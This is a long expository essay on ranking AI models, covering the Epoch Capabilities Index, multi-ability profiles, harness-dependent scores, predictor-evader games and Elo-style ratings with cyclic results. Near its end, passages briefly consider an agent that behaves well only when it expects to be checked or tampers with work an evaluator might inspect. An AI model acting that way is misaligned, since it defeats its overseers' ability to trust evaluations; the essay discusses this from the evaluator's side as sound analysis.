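Ordinary factor analysis needs most agents to have taken most of the tests, and few models have. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a way round this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method on 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible combinations. It uses the formula from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item:

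$$\text{expected score} = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope, or discrimination.

We can compare two models that share no benchmark by using a third model that shares one with each. Suppose all slopes equal 1. X scores 73% on benchmark P, which puts it 1 unit above P's difficulty. Y scores 88% on P, so it is 2 units above P and 1 above X. Y also scores 50% on benchmark Q, so Q's difficulty equals Y's ability. Z takes only Q and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above Y and therefore 2 above X. This comparison assumes that P and Q measure the same ability. If P tests translation and Q tests programming, we can't use Y's results to compare X and Z.

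In practice the slopes differ and the method has to estimate them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of equal difficulty with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore better separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML covers a wider range of capability.

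The index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. It put the original GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (90% interval 159.0 to 164.9) and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8). The last two intervals mostly overlap, so the index doesn't establish which of those models is more capable. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167.

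Ho and colleagues say that no single number fully describes a model, and that they assumed one for simplicity. Their formula still fits well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Because those scores were also used in the fit, this shows that one number summarises them well but not that it would predict new ones. A better check uses time horizons, which the evaluation organisation METR bases on how long tasks take humans. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. They report that capability accounts for 85% of the variation.

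### What the single number misses

The largest errors vary by model family and type of task. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability estimate predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Burnham found a similar pattern in his second component, which he calls "Claudiness". A model scores higher on it for doing well on office and computer tasks, and lower for doing well on vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude.

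Burnham offers two explanations for the much larger first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. He takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's concentration on programming agents didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

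Psychologists have had the same argument about people. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose people have 100 independent abilities, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests then share 36 abilities on average, so their scores correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. An evaluator who only wants to rank today's models doesn't need to know which explanation is right. The answer matters for future models, because if the pattern is contingent, a developer could break it by training a specialist.

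In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) reject the idea of an underlying trait and propose measuring breadth of performance directly. They note that models that score higher on ARC-AGI don't necessarily do better on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

### From a population to two agents

A factor that explains most of the variance in a population can still leave most pairs of agents incomparable. Suppose one factor accounts for 80% of the variance on each of twelve tests, which is close to the result in *One Capability or Many?*. Assume also that scores are normally distributed and that the remaining 20% is independent from test to test. If we pick two agents at random, the one higher on the factor will score lower on any given test about 15% of the time. In about 57% of pairs, each agent will beat the other on at least one of the twelve tests, which makes them incomparable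 by the definition used for the four agents and three tests.

Agents close together on the factor are even harder to rank. Two agents half a standard deviation apart are incomparable about 96% of the time. Some of these reversals would come from luck and would disappear with repeated testing. The rest would reflect lasting differences, such as those between Claude and Gemini models.

The factor's share also depends on which agents are in the sample. In the example, the general factor contributes 0.8 of the variance and the leftovers 0.2. If the sample includes only similar agents, whose variance on the general factor is a tenth as large, the factor contributes 0.08 and the leftovers still contribute 0.2, so the factor's share drops from 80% to 29%. Buyers and regulators usually want to compare the leading models, which are similar in this way.

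### Many scales instead of one

The ADeLe Team, which developed the ADeLe method for rating tasks by the abilities they demand, objects to factor analysis for a related reason. If every model in a sample has an ability, or every model lacks it, the models don't differ on it, so no factor will represent it. The team thinks this explains much of the disagreement over the number of factors, since each study used a different generation of models and a limited set of tests.

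ADeLe therefore fixes its scales in advance. Its first version has 18, which cover abilities such as reasoning, attention and comprehension, as well as knowledge of various sciences. Experts wrote a rubric for each scale, and every task is rated on all 18 for how much it demands. The team then gives the tasks to a model and records how its success rate falls as each demand rises. This produces a profile of 18 abilities, which can be compared with the demands of a new task to predict whether the model will succeed.

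The ADeLe Team tested its method's predictions on 15 models, using a standard measure of how well predictions separate successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 for kinds of task that weren't used in the fit. By the team's own assessment, its profiles explain and predict more than any single dimension can. All 15 models date from before March 2025, when the team first released the method.

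The rubrics also show that most benchmarks test a mix of abilities. The team compared what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with what their tasks demand, and gave each a validity score. The highest score was 40%, and nine scored zero. If benchmarks with different names share many unstated demands, their scores should correlate, according to Thomson's argument.

Scoring models on 18 scales gives only a partial order, because one model can be ahead of another on some scales and behind on others. There may still be a strong general factor, since models that score higher on one scale may also tend to score higher on the rest. Profiles across the scales help in comparing two models for a particular job. A model that is weaker at mathematics but stronger at comprehension may be the better choice for summarising contracts.

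### What exactly has the score?

A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model its task and manages its working notes. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

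The same model counts as two different agents when it runs on two different harnesses, and both scores are correct. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which makes sense for comparing models. Someone who wants to know what the system can do at its best needs the higher score. Comparing one model's score on its developer's harness with another's on the standard harness doesn't serve either purpose.

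A model's ECI can combine one agent's result in mathematics with another's in programming, because Epoch takes the model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as thinking time. Ho and colleagues add that results from outside sources generally don't use the same harness for every model.

### Are the units arbitrary?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Benchmark data can't establish this. Suppose we replace every capability $C$ with $2^{(C-130)/5}$, do the same for difficulties, and rewrite the formula to match. All the predicted scores stay the same, but capabilities of 140, 150 and 160 become 4, 16 and 64, so progress of 10 points a year becomes a fourfold increase each year. The gaps on the ECI come from the choice of formula and from the assumption that scores on every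 benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and slope.

The choice of unit affects claims about the speed of progress, but not the ranking of models. When Epoch launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. A graph of ECI can therefore look like a straight line while a graph of time horizons for the same models curves sharply upwards, even though both put the models in the same order. Epoch says that ECI values mean nothing in isolation, and that a linear trend in ECI doesn't imply a linear trend in anything else.

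The choice of benchmarks can change the ranking. Benchmark designers look for tasks that current models fail and that distinguish the leading models from each other, and they replace tests that have become too easy. If most new tests involve programming, the index gives programming more weight, and models that are good at it rise in the ranking. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. Developers also train for well-known benchmarks and publish their most flattering results.

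Epoch tries to limit these effects by choosing varied benchmarks, running some tests itself and collecting independent leaderboards regardless of their results. It concedes that the index will overestimate some models whose developers optimise for benchmarks. It also publishes separate scores for particular fields. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these scores keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index. Ho and colleagues suggest that users give more weight to the benchmarks they trust or care about. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would keep their order under almost any reasonable selection of benchmarks. But Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are less than a point apart, so a few new programming benchmarks could reverse their order even if neither model changed.

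## What happens when an agent and its evaluator try to predict each other?

The benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index don't adapt to the models they test. When an agent and its opponent each try to predict the other, the agent's success also depends on how well its way of reasoning suits that opponent. Even in a children's game, this can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

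### Levels of reasoning

Suppose a level 0 agent always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, and each higher-level agent expects an opponent one level below it and plays the move that beats that opponent. Level 1 then plays paper, level 2 plays scissors, and level 3 plays rock again. Level 2 beats level 1 and level 3 beats level 2, but level 1 beats level 3. The moves repeat every three levels, so a level 5 agent plays scissors and loses to level 0, which doesn't reason about its opponent at all.

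This cycle depends on every agent assuming that its opponent is exactly one level below it. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) simulates agents that don't make this assumption. A zero-order agent only looks for patterns in the opponent's past moves, so if the opponent has mostly played paper, it plays scissors. A first-order agent also considers what the opponent will conclude from the agent's own past moves. If the agent has mostly played paper, it expects the opponent to play scissors, so it plays rock. A second-order agent also considers that the opponent may reason like a first-order agent. If that opponent has mostly played paper, the opponent will expect scissors and switch to rock, so the second-order agent plays paper.

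Each agent also keeps the predictions of the lower orders, and gives more weight to an order of reasoning when it is more confident that this order predicts its opponent. A second-order agent can therefore play like a zero-order one when that works better. De Weerd and colleagues found that first-order and second-order agents clearly outperformed opponents with less ability to model others, but that third-order reasoning added comparatively little.

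The pattern held in four games, including a version of rock-paper-scissors with five moves, so the small gain from the third order isn't just a result of having only three moves. In the fourth game, Limited Bidding, each player holds tokens numbered 1 to 5 and uses each once, and the higher token wins the round. De Weerd and colleagues show that with three tokens and perfectly rational players, choosing the opening token is a form of rock-paper-scissors, even though the game looks more like a test of planning. Opening with 2 beats opening with 1, and 3 beats 2, but 1 beats 3 by half a point on average, because the player who gives up the first round keeps the better tokens for the other two.

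Ranking the simulated agents by depth of modelling worked reasonably well because a deeper agent could do everything a shallower one could. But the agents all shared one design and differed only in depth. Agents that look for different kinds of patterns may not fit such a ranking.

### Predictors and evaders

Simulations can't show whether some cleverer agent would beat every opponent, but in a simpler game it is possible to prove that none does. *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (Hibbard, 2008) describes a game between two computer programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The predictor wins if the two bits match, and the evader wins if they differ. Both then see what the other chose. The predictor learns to predict the evader if it wins every round from some point on, and the evader learns to evade the predictor if it meets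 the same condition.

An agent under test could be either the predictor or the evader. When an evaluator tries to forecast what the agent will do, the evaluator is the predictor, and an agent that behaves differently from the forecast is the evader. The roles are reversed when a student guesses which questions will be on an exam and the examiner wants to avoid the obvious ones.

An evader can beat any given predictor by running a copy of it. The predictor's next bit depends only on the evader's past bits, so the evader can feed those bits to the copy, get the predictor's next bit, and output the opposite, which wins every round. Likewise, a predictor can beat any given evader by running a copy of it and outputting the same bit as the copy.

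If the predictor and the evader each try to simulate the other, neither finishes, because each simulation must include a simulation of the other. Hibbard avoids this problem by requiring every program to produce a bit in every round, which means a successful simulator needs more computing time than the program it simulates.

Simulation also works when a player knows only roughly how much computing power its opponent has. Hibbard proves that for any computable limit on running time, some predictor learns to predict every evader that stays within the limit, and he gives a simpler version of the proof in a second paper. *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (Hibbard, 2011) replaces programs with finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. In each round, the evader's current state and the predictor's last bit determine the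 evader's next state and next bit.

An evader with a single state has no memory, so its bit can depend only on the last prediction. There are four such evaders. One always outputs 0, one always outputs 1, one copies the last prediction, and one outputs its opposite. By convention, the prediction before round 1 counts as 0.

The predictor in Hibbard's proof keeps a list of these four candidates in that order. In each round it outputs what the first candidate on the list would output. It then crosses off every candidate whose output for that round differs from the evader's actual bit.

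| Evader | Its bits in rounds 1–5 | Predictions | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Constant 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 |
| Copy | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Negate | 1 1 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 0 1 | 2 |

Against the negating evader, the predictor starts with 0 and sees a 1. This eliminates constant 0 and copy, which would both have output 0. Constant 1 is now first on the list, and it fits round 2 because the evader outputs 1 again. In round 3 the evader outputs 0, which eliminates constant 1. Only the right candidate remains, so the predictor makes no more errors.

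The predictor never distinguishes the copying evader from the opponent that always outputs 0. It keeps predicting 0 and the evader keeps copying it, so both opponents produce the same outputs. The predictions are correct in either case.

The method works for evaders with any fixed number of states. There are only finitely many such evaders, so the list of candidates is finite. Each error removes at least one wrong candidate, and the right one always stays on the list, so the number of errors is limited.

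Hibbard proves the mirror result by flipping the same program's output. The program now keeps a list of predictors, predicts which bit its opponent will choose, and outputs the other one. So for any number $m$, some evader learns to evade every predictor with up to $m$ states. Since every finite-state machine has some number of states, no predictor can predict all evaders and no evader can evade all predictors, so neither side has a best player.

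### Hibbard's measure and what it hides

A single scale can exist without a best player, just as whole numbers are ordered without there being a largest one. Hibbard defines a predictor's intelligence as the largest $m$ for which it learns to predict every evader with up to $m$ states. A predictor that can't learn to predict all four one-state evaders gets 0. Hibbard ranks predictors with the same $m$ by $t$, the round after which the predictor makes no more errors against any evader with up to $m$ states. A lower $t$ is better.

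The predictor in the table has level 1 and $t = 3$. It doesn't reach level 2, because it fails against a two-state evader that outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. By the end of round 2, the predictor has ruled out every candidate. Hibbard's program outputs 0 from then on, which is wrong in every second round.

Every predictor's level is finite. An evader can simulate a predictor with $s$ states by tracking the predictor's state and its own last bit, which takes at most $2s$ states. This evader wins every round, so the predictor's level is below $2s$.

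The measure ranks all finite-state predictors on one scale, but predictors on the same level can have different strengths. For example, a twin of the predictor in the table could output 1 instead of 0 once its list is empty. The two behave identically against one-state evaders and both fail against the alternating evader, so both have level 1 and $t = 3$. The original learns to predict an evader that outputs 0, then 1, then 0 for ever, but the twin is wrong in every round after the first. If the evader instead outputs 0 once and then 1 for ever, the twin learns to predict it and the original doesn't. Neither predictor's set of predictable evaders contains the other's, so the two are incomparable in the same way as agents A and B, which passed different tests, even though the measure ranks them equally.

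The measure can also rank one predictor above another when the two are incomparable. For example, we can change the predictor that Hibbard's method gives for ten-state evaders so that it predicts 1 until the evader first outputs a 1. The changed predictor fails against constant 0, so it drops to level 0, but it still learns to predict every evader with up to ten states that ever outputs a 1 against it, including the alternating evader. The measure ranks it below the simple predictor in the table, which can't predict the alternating evader.

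Hibbard's level is a worst-case score, since one failure against a simple evader limits it however well the predictor does against other evaders. It suits someone who needs a guarantee, such as an evaluator who must anticipate every agent below a certain level of sophistication, but it is a poor measure of how many evaders a predictor can handle.

### Ranking growth rates

The number of states is an obvious measure of a finite-state machine's size. For ordinary programs, Hibbard uses running time instead. He takes a list of functions $g_1, g_2, g_3, \ldots$, each giving a number of computing steps for every round. Level $m$ contains the evaders whose running time eventually stays below the largest value that any of the first $m$ functions has reached so far. The list contains all the primitive recursive functions, those a program can compute using only loops whose length it fixes before they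 start.

The functions can be listed in any order. Hibbard suggests starting with functions with small values, such as the constants 1 to 100 followed by 100 functions that grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the list started with 1,000 constants instead, a predictor that can handle evaders with slowly growing running times would score about 900 points higher.

Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, separate two ideas in this measure. The first is to judge a predictor by how fast evaders' running times can grow with the predictor still able to predict them. The second is a particular way of ranking growth rates, which they describe as somewhat arbitrary. Any other ranking method gives a different measure of intelligence, or at least a different classification.

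Growth rates have no natural linear order. We can say that $f$ outgrows $g$ if $f(n)$ is larger than $g(n)$ from some $n$ onwards. This relation is transitive, but some functions overtake each other infinitely often, and then neither outgrows the other. For example, if $f$ makes enormous jumps at even values of $n$ and $g$ does so at odd values, whichever function has just jumped is far ahead.

The choice of list can then reverse the order of two predictors. Suppose P simulates its opponents within a time limit of $f(n)$ and Q within $g(n)$. Then P learns to predict every evader that stays below $f$, and Q learns to predict every evader that stays below $g$. If the jumps are large enough, an evader with time limit $g$ can simulate P in full at odd $n$ and output the opposite bit, so P never learns to predict it. An evader with time limit $f$ can do the same to Q at even $n$. A list that starts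 with $f$ therefore puts P on level 1 and Q on level 0, and a list that starts with $g$ does the reverse.

Alexander and Hibbard also prove that real numbers can't measure growth rates in general. Suppose every function from whole numbers to whole numbers gets a real number, faster-growing functions get larger numbers, and the numbers have no upper limit. Choose functions $f_0, f_1, f_2, \ldots$ so that the number for $f_n$ is greater than $n$, and let

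$$g(n) = f_0(n) + f_1(n) + \cdots + f_n(n) + 1.$$

Then $g$ outgrows every $f_n$, so its number must be greater than every whole number, which is impossible for a real number.

This theorem is less damaging to a scale of AI capability than it sounds, because it also covers functions that no program can compute. The running times of real programs are computable, and there are only countably many computable functions because there are only countably many programs. The proof above doesn't apply to them, because $g$ may not be computable, and we can extend their partial order to a complete ranking by real numbers. But there are many such rankings, which order functions like $f$ and $g$ differently, and nothing about the functions gives us a reason to prefer one.

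Alexander and Hibbard compare several alternatives. Big-O notation sorts growth rates into overlapping classes instead of giving each one a number. Two other methods compare functions with a standard sequence whose positions are ordinals, numbers that continue counting past infinity. The "slow-growing" sequence places $n^2$ and $n^3$ far apart, but the early entries of the "fast-growing" sequence are $n+1$, $2n$ and $2^n n$, so $n^2$ and $n^3$ both fall between the second and third. The fast-growing sequence can rank stronger predictors, but it separates fewer of the weaker ones. The most precise measures they consider use hyperreal numbers, which depend on a rule called an ultrafilter to settle every comparison. Mathematicians can prove that such a rule exists but cannot write one down.

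Even after choosing a measure, nobody could calculate it for every predictor. Alexander and Hibbard prove that no program can always tell which of two predictors has the higher level. They take a weak predictor, a strong one and an arbitrary program M, and build a third predictor that copies the weak one while M runs and the strong one once M stops. The third predictor ranks above the weak one exactly when M stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every M, whether it stops.

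A finite number of rounds also wouldn't show whether an agent is a perfect predictor. An agent that plays badly for a million rounds and perfectly afterwards counts as one, because the measure depends only on the rounds after the last error.

### When programs need not finish

So far, predictors and evaders are in symmetrical positions. The philosopher Michael Scriven used an informal version of their game to argue that human beings are inherently unpredictable. Lewis and Richardson's reply depended on whether the players can finish their calculations. Brand and Dowe (2016) show in *The IMP game* how much finishing matters. Their game is iterated matching pennies, in which a pursuer tries to match the evader's bit. Each player's score is the share of rounds it wins in the long run.

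Players in this game choose a program once, at the start, and may choose it at random. Brand and Dowe prove that if every program has to produce a bit in every round, the game has no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one player would want to change theirs. Suppose the evader assigns a probability to each of infinitely many programs. A finite number of them, say a million, must account for 99% of the probability. A pursuer who knows the probabilities can write a program that contains those million, imitates the first, and moves to the next after each error. It then has a 99% chance of losing at most a million rounds and winning all the rest. An evader who knows the pursuer's probabilities can do the same.

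The advantage therefore goes to whoever chooses second, as in a contest to name the larger number. An evaluator chooses first by publishing an exam before developers build the agent, and second by designing the exam after studying the finished agent. The same evaluator and developers could get opposite results depending on who chooses first.

The symmetry disappears if programs may run for ever and an endless run counts as 0, the convention Brand and Dowe use. The pursuer can then go through a list of all possible programs, running each on the record of the game and moving to the next after a wrong prediction. If the program it is imitating never stops, the pursuer never stops either, and both bits count as 0. If the evader is the hundredth program on the list, the pursuer loses at most 99 rounds. The evader can't copy this strategy, because it would need to output 1 whenever the pursuer's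 program runs for ever, and no program can recognise all such cases.

Whether this result favors evaluators who want to predict agents depends on how the game counts endless runs. If an endless run counts as 0 for the pursuer and 1 for the evader, the evader, rather than the pursuer, loses only finitely many rounds. Nobody could referee either version, since a referee would have to know that a program will never stop. Real tests have deadlines, so a program must answer in time or forfeit the round. Every run then ends, and the pursuer no longer has a special advantage.

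### Tests that simulate the agent

In Hibbard's game, each player sees only what the other has done. An evaluator who has a copy of the agent can also find out what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Reinforcement learning trains agents through rewards, which in an ordinary environment depend only on the agent's own actions. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that run a copy of the agent and base the agent's rewards on the copy's behaviour.

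One of their examples is a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent gains a point for pushing it and loses a point for not pushing it. In a room without one, the environment checks whether the agent would have pushed a button if there had been one. The agent loses a point if it would have and gains one if it wouldn't. Always pushing earns $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$ points per turn on average, and never pushing earns $+0.5$.

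Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning agents for 100,000 steps. Their average rewards were −0.24, −0.45, −0.47 and −0.50, all worse than the zero an agent would average by tossing a coin. The agents could observe that pushing a button always earned a reward. To do better, they would have had to learn that the same habit caused their losses in the other rooms.

Such environments can also distinguish between agents that ordinary tests cannot. Alexander and colleagues describe an agent that always takes action $a$. A second agent takes $a$ unless it has already taken action $b$, in which case it takes $b$. It never takes $b$ for the first time, so the two agents behave identically in every ordinary environment. But an environment that simulates the agent can give the copy a false history in which it has taken $b$, and reward the agent if the copy responds with $a$, which only the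 first agent's copy does.

An environment could just as well reward the response $b$, which would reverse the order. The two agents tie in every ordinary environment but become incomparable once $G$, the collection of graders and opponents that matter, includes environments that simulate them. Developers can do something similar in practice by running copies of a language model on invented conversations. Such tests belong in $G$ if the evaluator wants to know what an agent would do in a situation that hasn't occurred yet, but they are irrelevant to how well it does ordinary work.

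Alexander and colleagues propose a weighted average of an agent's rewards over all such environments, with more weight on simpler ones. This gives every agent one number, as a leaderboard does. The weights depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, because an environment with a short description in one language may have a long one in another.

### Bounded agents that can randomise

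Most of these proofs rely on opponents with no practical limit on computing power. There are $20^{20}$, or about $10^{26}$, ways to program a ten-state evader, and Hibbard's predictor has to keep track of all of them. The obstacle is the amount of calculation between errors rather than the number of errors. A predictor that went with the majority of the remaining candidates would make at most 86 errors, because each error would eliminate at least half of those candidates.

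Hibbard makes the same point about his universal predictor. One physicist estimates that the universe can have performed no more than $10^{120}$ elementary operations in its history. A time limit of $2^n$ steps in round $n$ exceeds that number after about 400 rounds. The predictor that can handle every evader within this limit exists mathematically, but nobody could build it.

Randomness is a second reason for caution, because an agent that tosses a fair coin in every round wins half the time against any opponent. The opponent has nothing to simulate. This is the equilibrium of matching pennies when players can randomise in every round. Hibbard points out that it requires true randomness, since an opponent with enough computing power can predict the output of a pseudo-random generator, a program whose bits only look random. In practice, a good generator may be enough. If it starts from a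 secret 128-bit key, an opponent who tries a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and nobody knows a much faster method for the best generators.

Hibbard also tested simpler players, which used lookup tables to learn each other's habits. Their tables grew when they won rounds and shrank when they lost. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually took all the computing resources and kept them. When Hibbard made random moves more frequent, neither player could keep everything. He takes the first result as evidence of an unstable arms race at realistic levels of computing power. But the rule that winners get larger tables makes an early lead grow, so the experiment is weak evidence about contests in which computing power stays fixed.

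People are poor at producing random sequences, and Brockbank and Vul, in *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, found strong evidence that people exploit their opponents' patterns over 300 rounds. Skill in prediction matters against such opponents, and an agent that randomises gives up the chance to use it. De Weerd and colleagues note that the random strategy earned only an average score in rock-paper-scissors programming competitions. The champion in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponents' moves and allowed for the possibility that they were doing the same.

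Randomising prevents anyone from beating an agent consistently, but it doesn't restore a single order. Suppose that, on average, a second-order agent beats a first-order agent and the first-order agent beats a zero-order agent. A fourth agent plays at random and breaks even with all three. If breaking even means that two agents are equally capable, then all four are equal, even though some beat others. Treating the even results as differences too small to detect fails too. If an agent wins only when it is more than a fixed margin above its opponent, the second-order agent must be more than two margins above the zero-order agent, so the random agent can't be within one margin of both.

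An Elo rating would put the random agent somewhere in the middle and wrongly predict that it loses to the second-order agent. The middle position is still a reasonable summary of the random agent's results against a fixed group of opponents.

All of this concerns games in which an agent's only weakness is being predictable. In most capability tests, a correct answer is still correct if the evaluator predicted it, and being unpredictable doesn't make an agent more capable. If an agent can't factor large numbers, for example, answering at random won't help. Prediction matters when an agent prepares for the questions it expects, or behaves well only when it expects to be checked.

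Evaluators can randomise too. If an agent tampers with one of ten pieces of work and the evaluator inspects one at random, the evaluator finds the tampering 10% of the time, however well the agent predicts evaluators. An exam that draws its questions at random from a large fixed pool works similarly, provided the agent can't study the whole pool. The agent's average score depends on how well it answers questions from the pool, and guessing which ones will come up doesn't help. Randomising turns an adversarial test back into an ordinary one, but the evaluator can no longer target a particular agent's weaknesses.

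## How can agents be ranked when their results run in cycles?

When agents compete directly, an agent's average result depends on which opponents are in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. All three average 50%. If an exact copy of A joins the pool and breaks even with A, A's average stays at 50%. C's average rises because C usually beats both A and its copy, and B's falls because B usually loses to both.

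| Agent | Average without the copy | Average with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| A's copy | – | 50% |
| B | 50% | 43.3% |
| C | 50% | 56.7% |

C now beats two opponents 70% of the time and one 30% of the time, for an average win rate of 56.7%. It looks like the best of the group, although no agent has changed. Elo ratings fitted to these results put C about 35 points above A and 70 points above B. These ratings predict that C will beat B 60% of the time, but it actually loses 70% of those games.

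Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, warn that copies of an agent's weaker opponents can inflate its Elo rating in this way. With eight copies of A in the pool, C would average 66% and B 34%. This can happen unintentionally. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, note that developers can easily release several closely related versions of a language model, which crowd a leaderboard.

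### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Most results are neither purely cyclic nor perfectly ordered. Balduzzi and colleagues separate the two parts using the mathematics of HodgeRank, a ranking method that Jiang and colleagues published in 2011. They first convert the probability $p_{ij}$ that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ into log-odds, which are 0 for an even contest and positive if $i$ is the favourite. Agent $i$'s rating $r_i$ is its average log-odds against all $n$ agents, counting 0 for itself. The difference between two agents' ratings is the transitive part of their result, and whatever remains is the cyclic part $c_{ij}$:

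$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}.$$

Elo can predict every win rate exactly only if all the cyclic parts are zero. With the original A, B and C, each favourite's log-odds of winning are 0.85, so every agent's log-odds average 0 and the results are entirely cyclic.

We can apply the same split to three agents from an earlier example, where X beats Y 76% of the time, Y beats Z 76% of the time and X beats Z 60% of the time.

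| Contest | Win rate | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 76% | 1.15 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Y against Z | 76% | 1.15 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| X against Z | 60% | 0.41 | 1.04 | −0.63 |

We can still rank these agents in the order X, Y, Z, but the cyclic part makes up 43% of the total sum of squares. The cyclic part measures how far the results depart from Elo's predictions. These departures can distort an average even when one agent is clearly the best. If we add three copies of Z, Y averages 65.6% and X only 63.2%, even though X beats every other agent. If the cyclic part were zero, adding copies would not change the gaps between Elo ratings.

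The split also works for tests if we treat each test as an opponent. The cyclic part then disappears only if every score equals the agent's average skill minus the test's difficulty. This condition is stricter than additivity in conjoint measurement, which allows an evaluator to rescale the scores first.

Copying an agent can also change the split. Adding a copy of A to the original three agents raises C's average log-odds from 0 to 0.21 and lowers B's from 0 to −0.21, which creates a transitive part where there was none.

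### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues extend Elo by giving each agent a position in a plane, with coordinates $x_i$ and $y_i$, as well as a rating. The predicted log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ become

$$r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j.$$

The added term favours $i$ if $j$ lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from $i$ around the centre of the plane. If we place A, B and C at equal distances from the centre, a third of a turn apart, each has the advantage over the next one anticlockwise. With equal ratings and a distance of 0.99, the formula predicts all three 70% win rates. More complicated cycles may need more than one plane.

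Balduzzi and colleagues tested the formula on published results for eight Go programs, seven of them versions of AlphaGo. Three of the programs form a cycle.

| Contest | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network against AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

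Multidimensional Elo identifies the likely winner in all three contests, while Elo does so in only one. But multidimensional Elo uses three numbers for each of the eight programs, or 24 in total, and the programs form only 28 pairs. Some of its better fit may therefore come from its extra flexibility.

### Nash averaging

Another approach changes how much each opponent counts. Balduzzi and colleagues imagine two players who each choose a mixture of agents, such as half A and half B. One agent is drawn at random from each mixture, the two agents play, and each player's payoff is the log-odds that their agent wins. At least one mixture has an expected payoff of zero or more against every mixture the other player could choose. If both players choose it, neither can do better by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. If several mixtures qualify, they use the one that spreads its weight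 most evenly. An agent's Nash average is its average log-odds of beating agents drawn from that mixture.

For the original A, B and C, the mixture gives each agent a weight of one third. When the copy joins, A and its copy share A's third, so they get one sixth each, while B and C keep their thirds. C's average win rate against this mixture is

$$\tfrac16(70\%) + \tfrac16(70\%) + \tfrac13(30\%) + \tfrac13(50\%) = 50\%,$$

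where the last term is C against itself. The same calculation gives 50% for every other agent. The log-odds also average 0, so all the agents have equal Nash averages and the copy makes no difference.

If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every agent's rating depends only on its results against that one. An agent can then rank below another that it usually beats. In the example of X, Y and Z, Z ranks above Y because Z wins 40% of its games against X and Y wins only 24%, even though Y beats Z 76% of the time.

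Tiny changes in the data can also cause large changes in the ratings. Suppose agent 1 beats agent 2 and agent 2 beats agent 3, both 82% of the time, while agent 3 beats agent 1 50.1% of the time. This is a cycle, so all three have equal ratings. If agent 3's win rate against agent 1 falls to 49.9%, agent 1 gets all the weight, and agent 2's rating drops to the log-odds of an 18% win rate. An evaluator would need about a million games between agents 1 and 3 to distinguish these cases.

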